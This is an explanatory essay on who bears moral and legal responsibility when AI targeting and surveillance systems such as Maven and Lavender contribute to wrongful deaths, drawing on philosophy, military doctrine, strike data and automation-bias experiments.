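# Who is responsible for what AI does in military targeting and surveillance, and does responsibility pass to the government that buys it?

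## What does it mean to be responsible for what an AI system does?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies and use them to choose military targets and to watch people. The systems sort through drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports faster than any staff could, and pick out places or people that seem worth attention. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the armed forces. It has used language models from other firms, including Anthropic's Claude. When such a system contributes to a wrongful death, or to the surveillance of someone who did nothing wrong, several parties were involved: the company that trained the model, the company that built it into a product, the government that bought it, and the people who acted on its output. These parties, as well as philosophers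 and lawyers, disagree about how to divide the responsibility, especially whether it passes to the government with the sale.

Part of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a sea captain, which appears in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The doctors thought him sane, and so responsible for his actions.

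"Responsible" has the same range of meanings when applied to an airstrike. Suppose an air force bombs a bakery on the edge of a town and kills eleven people. Its targeting software had rated the building as a probable weapons store because lorries came and went before dawn. An analyst had passed on the software's suggestion, a commander had approved it, and a pilot had released the bomb.

### The senses of responsibility

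The pilot, the analyst, the commander and the software are all causally responsible for the deaths. The software is included because nobody would have looked more closely at the building without its rating. Causal responsibility means only having contributed to what happened, and it does not settle who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

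A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Suppose the file on the bakery held a week-old photograph of customers queuing at the door, and the analyst had time to open it but did not bother. The families would have good reason to resent that. Moral responsibility requires a causal role in the outcome, though that role can be indirect. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a scientist releases a poison in a laboratory on someone's orders, and the person who gave the order is also morally responsible.

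Responsibility attached to a role is a duty. The commander's post came with a duty to take care that the building was a military one before approving an attack on it. The commander would have had that duty even if the building had turned out to contain rockets.

Someone who is accountable for an outcome has to explain it to others and face consequences for it, whether or not they deserve blame. The air force owes the families an explanation even if everyone involved did careful work and the photograph never existed. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, calls the explaining part "answerability" and gives the example of a car owner who comes home to find that somebody has driven into the car. The owner shouldn't blame the driver at once, because the steering may have failed or a child may have run into the road, but can expect to hear what happened and can criticise a driver who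 shrugs and walks off. Duff thinks that people have to answer in this way even for pure accidents. If that is right, a company can owe an explanation for what its product did even when nobody has yet shown that the company did something wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment. In the bakery case, a court might order the defence ministry to compensate the families. Criminal law usually requires fault as well, but not always. Duff gives the example of letting polluting matter into protected waters, an offence people can commit even if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that they were doing it. Duff finds such convictions unjust because they separate liability from blame.

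### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about it. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Control comes in degrees, so an analyst who can freely reject a suggestion has more of it than one whose superiors expect a steady flow of approvals. To know enough, the analyst would have to be aware that she was passing on a target, that people might die, and that passing it on was wrong, or at least be aware of the facts that made it wrong. Some accounts also require her to be aware that she could have done something else.

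Ignorance is therefore an excuse, unless the person is to blame for it. For example, a new gym employee presses a wall button, thinking it controls the lights, and starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. He didn't know the button would do this, but if a sign above it gave a clear warning and he never read it, most philosophers would still blame him. The analyst who left the photograph unopened is in much the same position.

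The usual test is whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, but philosophers disagree about how much a person has to foresee. Some require foresight of the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to foresee that somebody might get hurt. This matters a great deal for suppliers, because nobody at the company that trained the targeting model could have foreseen deaths at this bakery, but anyone there could have foreseen that the model would sometimes choose a wrong target.

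Michael Zimmerman and a few others take the stricter view that people are to blame for failing to find something out only if they knew at the time that the failure was wrong. Applied consistently, this view excuses many people, including managers of a software company who never thought about how an army would use their product. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people could then escape blame by not thinking about the subject. The objection seems decisive for a company that sells to armed forces, since having a military customer is reason enough to think about how the product will be used.

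### Can the AI system itself be responsible?

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, with instructions for calculating with them. During training, the developer's computers feed the model examples, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly to bring the two closer, repeating this an enormous number of times. A trained image model might take a satellite picture and return a score of 0.87 for "military vehicle". A language model takes a text and returns probabilities for what comes next, which a program uses to pick one continuation after another. If a model's outputs link lorries before dawn with weapons, that link came from the training data. Nobody wrote it as a rule, and the engineers may not know it is there.

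The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) reports that most philosophers agree current computer systems are not moral agents, in the sense of agents that can bear moral responsibility. Their reasons differ. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility belongs to agents who own what they do as a commitment. A language model only maps inputs to outputs, and Keshet does not count a random draw among likely words as a choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contains another argument, that blame makes sense only when the one blamed can feel it in some way, which present software cannot. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, point to the rigid boundaries of the pre-programmed objectives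 within which AI systems operate. This last argument looks the weakest, now that developers sell models that plan and carry out long tasks with little direction. The other two do not depend on how capable the system is. If they are sound, the targeting software was not aware that there were people in the bakery and made no choice of its own.

A minority disagrees. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity without consciousness could act for moral reasons and be responsible. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems might, under certain conditions, qualify as responsible agents, as corporations do.

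This argument makes little difference to the bakery case. If the software were a moral agent, it would be to blame along with the people responsible, just as a soldier who obeys a bad order is to blame along with the officer who gave it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson raises a more practical objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that talk of responsible machines draws attention away from those who design and deploy them.

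### The steps of a targeting decision

Targeting procedures vary between armed forces. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the American procedure, which starts with what the commander wants to achieve. In plain terms, the next steps are finding, identifying, checking and approving a target, striking it, and assessing the result.

Finding means searching the available intelligence for places, equipment or people whose loss would weaken the enemy. Identifying means establishing what the thing is and what it does. Establishing what it does is harder. The Air Force warns that analysts can seldom observe a target's function directly and often have to infer it, sometimes with a good deal of speculation. The mistake about the bakery was a wrong inference about what the lorries carried, since the sensors had recorded the building and the lorries correctly.

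Checking has two parts. In vetting, specialists from the wider intelligence community review the evidence. In validation, staff ask whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and they should keep asking until the strike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack. A legal assessment has to come first, covering military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, whether civilian harm would be out of proportion to the military gain, and precautions. NATO keeps entries not yet validated on a separate list of candidates, and a new suggestion from the software would be at most a candidate.

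A commander receives a ranked list of targets and approves all or part of it. Planners then assign aircraft and weapons, and a unit carries out the strike. The unit has its own duty to make sure that the target information is valid and accurate, so the pilot's squadron could not rely solely on the commander's approval. Finally, staff assess whether the strike had the intended effect and work out what to do next. Targets that turn up too late for the plan go through "dynamic targeting", which leaves staff much less time for all of these steps. The Air Force has since revised the publication and added requirements on mitigating and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

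AI can be used at any of these steps. In the bakery case, it did the finding and most of the identifying, and people did the rest, so the AI was a decision-support system.

### The chain of actors

Long before the analyst in the bakery strike sat down at a screen, the developer, the company that trains the model, had decided what data to train it on, which requests it should refuse, how to test it, and whether to sell it to an armed force. Developers also write a usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with the model. They know the model's general weaknesses better than anyone but may know almost nothing about a particular use. After one military raid, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in it, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Anthropic denied expressing concern.

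The integrator builds the model into a working product. Palantir, for example, makes Targeting Workbench, which the U.S. Air Force uses. Its AI tools can search unstructured material, such as documents, photographs and social media posts, for information about civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Integrators decide much of what reaches the model and what the operator sees, such as whether the screen shows the age of an image or how high a score must be before an entry appears. If the operator had to click three times to reach the photograph of the queue, that was also the integrator's design choice.

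The government buyer is the ministry, armed force or agency that acquires the system. It decides which tests the system must pass, what to use it for, and how many trained people will check its output. It knows the conflict in which the system is used, and it has, or could have, a record of what the system got right and wrong in the field, much of which it keeps secret from the suppliers. It is less likely to know what the training data contained.

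The commander decides on the particular strike. U.S. Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority for approving targets and accepting risk. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* makes this point in response to fears of autonomous targeting. But much of what a commander knows about a target comes from a summary that others prepared.

The operator, here the analyst, works with the software's output. She has the best view of the underlying images and the least influence over everything else, and she probably does not know how the software arrived at its rating. Judges in several American states have been in a similar position. They used software that scored a defendant's risk of reoffending, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2016 investigation showed that they did not fully understand how it calculated the scores, partly because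 the method was proprietary.

Knowledge and control are therefore spread along the chain, which makes it hard to tell who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A standard case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person. Many people had still acted badly, so the case differs from a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

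### What it could mean for responsibility to transfer

Automation can shift responsibility between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis on public offices where computers largely decide on fines, loans and benefits. Responsibility there had moved from the officials who deal with the public to the managers and computer experts who turn the rules into code. Those who hold that responsibility transfers to a government when it buys an AI system think it moves the other way, away from the people who build the system, and they could mean at least three things.

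One view is that the buyer's acceptance relieves the supplier of responsibility. The developer would have had responsibilities up to the sale, but none for the bakery. Some of the Pentagon's statements in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over contract terms lean toward this view. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that a spokesman wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. An official also told Semafor that the Pentagon has a responsibility to follow US law regardless of Anthropic's usage policy. Strictly, though, both statements concern authority and the duties of a role. Even if only the ministry decides, it takes a further argument to show that only the ministry is to blame.

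A weaker claim is that buying the system makes the buyer responsible too. The ministry has to answer for the bakery, and so does the supplier. On this view, one party's blame does not shrink because another is also to blame. For example, the person who orders a killing and the person who carries it out can both be fully to blame.

Perhaps only some duties pass from the developer to the ministry. The duty to verify each target plausibly belongs to the ministry once it has the system, because only the ministry has the evidence. The duty to warn of known defects seems to stay with the developer. Liability can pass by agreement, for instance if the ministry promises to pay any damages, but such an agreement does not determine who deserves blame.

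The three readings lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown the model mistaking night deliveries for military traffic, and the company kept quiet. If acceptance relieves the supplier, the company is not responsible. If the buyer merely joins those responsible, the company and the ministry both have to answer for the deaths. If only some duties pass to the buyer, the company failed in one that it still had. Now suppose the company sent the ministry a written warning and an official filed it unread. Relieving the supplier becomes much more attractive, and anyone who thinks the company is still responsible has to explain what more it should have done. It could have refused the sale, held the model back until it had fixed the fault, or monitored how the ministry used it, though the ministry might well not have allowed monitoring.

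## How does AI that surfaces targets differ from AI that acts on its own?

The software in the bakery case put a building on a list, and people did the rest. An autonomous weapon system would have found the building and attacked it without anyone approving that particular attack. Much of the public argument about AI in war treats such weapons as the main danger. Anthropic, for instance, wanted a contract that kept its technology out of fully autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That term would not have covered the reported use of Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, where it helped people choose targets that people then approved.

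### Maven, from sensor data to approval

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme set up to have software search drone video and other surveillance for things of military interest. Google was its first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System now brings the programme's data and AI models together on one screen. More than 20,000 military personnel were using it by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. The system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

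Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a barn. The video enters Maven along with satellite images, radar tracks and written intelligence reports. An image model gives each object it detects in the video a position, a label and a score. Somebody has to choose the score above which a detection appears on the screen. Lowering it reveals more of the lorries under trees, but also shows more tractors mistaken for lorries.

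A lorry becomes a target only when evidence connects it with an enemy unit, and much of that evidence is in text, which language models can read quickly. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites people familiar with the operations, who said that Claude and similar tools sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

In the Iran war, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by The Decoder. The same article cites the Guardian as reporting that Maven then recommends a weapon for each target, based on stocks and the weapon's past performance against similar targets, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. These accounts do not separate Claude's part from that of Palantir's other software, so an outsider can't tell whether a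 bad ranking would be the developer's fault or the integrator's.

Finally, the entry goes to people. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how a user moves a detection into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine separate systems. The change saves a lot of time. According to a Georgetown University study cited by The Decoder, one artillery unit used 20 people to do work that would have taken a staff of 2,000. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

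### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two systems of this type in Gaza. One of them, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that with the machine it produced 100 a day.

Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. At its peak the system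 listed about 37,000 people. Officers who checked a sample found that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The rate may have varied, because the officers said the threshold for inclusion changed during the war. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list by adding people against whom the evidence is weaker, which would probably raise the share of mistakes.

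The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. In both accounts, software organises information about people and a human approves the attack. The accounts conflict over how far officers treated the output as a decision already made, and the military has not released the records that could settle this.

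### Weapons that select and attack unaided

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which do not need approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track objects, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

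A "specific target group" has to be something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank, so a drone ordered to hit any tank of a given model would be autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers what they hit.

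The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals, as are some defensive systems, such as supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software like Maven, which gives its results to a commander, seems to fall outside it altogether, although the Pentagon's general AI principles still apply.

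In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite and asked how he would mitigate them if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text.

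In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. In the new text, it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

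Weapons that both find targets and attack them on their own have existed for decades. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect enemy radars and destroy them by itself. The V2U, a more recent Russian drone, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without any contact with an operator, according to Just Security. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a weapon acted on its own. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

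### Autonomy at each step

Labeling a whole system autonomous or semi-autonomous can mislead, as Anduril's Altius drone shows. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. The same drone could fit either label, depending on its settings and the orders its operator is given.

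It is more informative to ask, for each step, who or what carries it out.

| Step | Maven in Iran, as reported | Lavender, as its users described it | Altius, as its maker described its use | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Software | Software | Drone | Drone |
| Approving the particular target | Commander | Intelligence officer | Operator | Nobody |
| Carrying out the attack | Separate unit | Separate unit | Drone | Drone |
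| What the last human decision is about | A listed target | A listed person | A target on a screen | When and where to launch |

Maven and Lavender find candidate targets largely on their own but have no autonomy in attacking them. With a homing missile, by contrast, a person picks the target and the missile does everything afterwards. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets on Russian airfields, and the drones could keep flying towards them after losing the radio signal.

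International rules may not cover systems that automate only the early steps, such as finding targets. Governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United Nations definition covers only a single system that both selects and strikes a target, so it would leave out Maven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept. An armed force could use one product to find targets and another to attack them, and neither would meet the definition as long as a person pressed a button in between.

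### Does a person still decide?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", and a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives a respectable philosophical basis for this. It argues that when a second person freely and deliberately does harm, knowing the relevant facts, we normally attribute the harm to that person rather than to anyone who acted earlier. A commander who reads the file on a building and approves the strike, though free to refuse, seems to be such a person.

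A commander who approves a target can also examine it first, which the crew launching a Harpy cannot do. The crew chooses an area, a time and a class of object, and has to accept whatever the drone then finds. The commander has one building to consider, can ask for last week's photograph of it, and could catch any mistake visible in the evidence. The difference between recommending and acting therefore matters morally.

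Critics answer that much of the decision has been made by the time the commander sees the list. Suppose Maven ranks 400 possible targets on a day when there are aircraft for 50, and the staff work down from the top. The people at target 51 survive because of its rank, and a building that scored just under the threshold is never considered. The commander can remove entries but can't easily notice what is missing, such as a better target or the fact that a depot closed last year. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and software that supplies coordinates, a priority and a weapon has already done much of that.

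Human staffs have always drawn up lists for commanders, and people still regarded the commander as the one who decided. But a staff officer who leaves out the photograph can explain why and can be to blame for it. Software can do neither, so responsibility for its share of the work has to lead back to people, such as the engineers who designed the ranking or the officer who set the threshold. Without ever considering the bakery, they made a choice about all buildings at once, and in Lavender's case about almost everyone in Gaza.

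It is therefore more accurate to say that other people made part of the decision earlier, through the machine, than to say, as critics do, that the machine made part of it. The commander's approval does not remove those people's share of the responsibility. How much it adds to the commander's share depends on Hart and Honoré's condition that the person knows the relevant facts. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name belongs to a man knows almost nothing about him. In effect, the officer has approved a rule that men above a certain score may be killed, which puts the officer in much the same position as the Harpy's crew. The Harpy may be easier to defend, because it attacks air-defence radars, which few civilians operate.

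The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that commanders may become too willing to defer to the software, according to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. Experiments on human checking partly support this warning.

The public distinguishes fully autonomous weapons from other military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and degree of automation. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Respondents distinguished much less between the other uses. This suggests that a supplier which rules out autonomous weapons but permits target recommendation is acting in line with public opinion. The survey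 is weak evidence about responsibility, because few respondents can have known how short a human check of a recommended target might be.

### The Barisha strike

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026).

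A man called Barakat later told the American radio network NPR that he had been on his way home from work at an olive press. The attack blew off his right arm and killed the two friends who were driving him, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The American military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The error was treating the people inside as a threat, and as far as anyone has reported, humans made that judgment. This supports the view that the commander was responsible. But the attack probably wouldn't have happened without the detection, which reached the commander in the middle of a raid, when there was little time to find out more. If the detection came with no information about who was in the vehicle, those who chose to send such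 detections to a commander during combat were responsible for that choice.

### Does AI make strikes more accurate?

Suppliers often defend targeting software by saying it spares civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Airwars, which records civilian harm in conflicts, published a relevant analysis of Somalia in November 2026. American forces had fought the militant group al-Shabaab there for a decade before Maven arrived in December 2017.

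Bot Mutiny gives figures from Airwars, which compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The number of strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

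Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.4 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed some 60 people. The other 19 or so deaths came from more deaths per strike. The change from one in seven to one in five could easily have arisen by chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The Pentagon also let lower levels of command approve strikes (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

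The timing suggests that Maven was not the main cause of the increase in strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018, according to SpaceWar. Both periods averaged just under four strikes a month, so the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived. The pace then jumped, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to that jump, since finding more targets is one of its purposes, but the counts don't show that it did. A better test would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

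The study therefore does not show that Maven killed more civilians. But it weakens the claim that Maven protected them, because a large improvement in accuracy should have shown up in the data, and Airwars found no sign of one. Early Maven was also poor at detection. According to figures from Manson's book, cited by Bot Mutiny, the first models were right less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Nobody has said that these figures apply to Somalia. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, though today's models are surely better.

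Even so, total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the accuracy of each. If software halves the rate of civilian deaths per strike and the air force carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths will rise by 50 percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the better rate while its product contributed to a higher total. Whether that total was justified would depend on what the extra strikes achieved.

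Better records would answer some of these questions, but the military may not keep them. In February 2024, an American strike in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night of 85 strikes. An official said Maven had helped choose targets for the operation. The military later said it could not tell whether it had used AI for the strike that killed him, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*.

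## Can people still check targets when machines produce them so fast?

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for an hour would have taken 125 people working eight hours each. At one minute per target, one person could review them all in under 17 hours. At 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on a name from Lavender, it would take less than six hours.

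These figures are only an illustration. Military staffs prepare many targets before a war starts and can check them over months, so nobody had to review all 1,000 that day. But prepared files go out of date, which is one of the concerns about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Somebody has to check the files again shortly before the attack, when there is the least time to do it.

An armed force the size of America's could find 125 trained reviewers if it wanted them, but the trend is towards smaller staffs. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an army unit, the 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people did the work of 2,000. A Georgetown University team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors for the paper. In exercises, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that many people consider the most efficient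 in American military history. Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, which gives each person 72 seconds per decision if 20 people share the work.

The comparison measures output, and Probasco does not report how many wrong targets either cell let through. Much of the saving probably came from automating clerical work, which need not weaken the review. But some of the 2,000 people presumably also looked at the evidence, and any of them might have noticed the queue outside the bakery.

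### What a weak check lets through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 percent are wrong, the same rate that Israeli officers reportedly found in their sample of Lavender's output. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the 100 errors would let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 20 percent would let 80 through. The supplier's accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the number of wrongful attacks from that figure alone.

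More accurate software doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people tend to relax when a machine is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a new model cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, but reviewers went from catching 90 percent of errors to catching 20 percent, the number of wrong targets that got through would rise from 10 to 16 per 1,000. That drop in vigilance is invented, and a real one might be much smaller, but the buyer has to test the software and its reviewers together to find out.

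Reviewers can also trust a machine too little, an error psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A reviewer who overrules the software at random would catch some errors but also throw out good information, including some that protects civilians.

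### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine gave no warning. In targeting, an officer might approve a strike on a bakery because the software labelled it a weapons store, or overlook a school because the software never marked it as one.

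Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested. People changed their answers more often when told the testing had been extensive. Reliance also varied with knowledge of AI, in a pattern resembling the overconfidence of people who have learned a little about a subject.

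The participants in the earlier study were members of the public, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

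This is good news for the Pentagon, and the researchers think military training may explain it. The explanation may be simpler: the public were worse at the task, so they had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

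A bigger problem for applying the result to targeting is that everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer. An officer who opens an entry in Maven sees a target the software has already picked out. Committing to an answer first probably makes it easier to disagree with the AI. An integrator could build that step into the product by showing the image without the rating until the officer has recorded a judgment, but the government would have to give the officer time to make one.

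The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadet figure probably exaggerates distrust, making it look like a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included it. The calculation uses 516, so it seems to count nearly all of them, including those in which the cadet's first answer was right and there was nothing to change.

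*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 officer cadets in Australia watched short films of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried a correct label like those image-recognition software produces, some carried a wrong one and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions, even in a second group that watched blurred footage. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

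The sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers suggest that the cadets relied less on the labels because they had plenty of time. The cadets could also see the object for themselves, whereas an officer with a Lavender score can't see whether a man belongs to Hamas. The study is therefore better evidence about software that labels a rifle than about software that labels a militant.

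People seem to rely on the machine more when they can't easily judge for themselves. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants in a simulated drone war sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians. An AI agent then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could reverse their decision before choosing whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the agent's feedback was random. Participants strongly tended to trust it too much, and their confidence depended on whether it agreed with them. Taking advice on a hard question is reasonable if you have no cause to doubt the adviser. The effect on confidence is more worrying, because an officer could feel surer of a target after the software agreed, without having learned anything about it.

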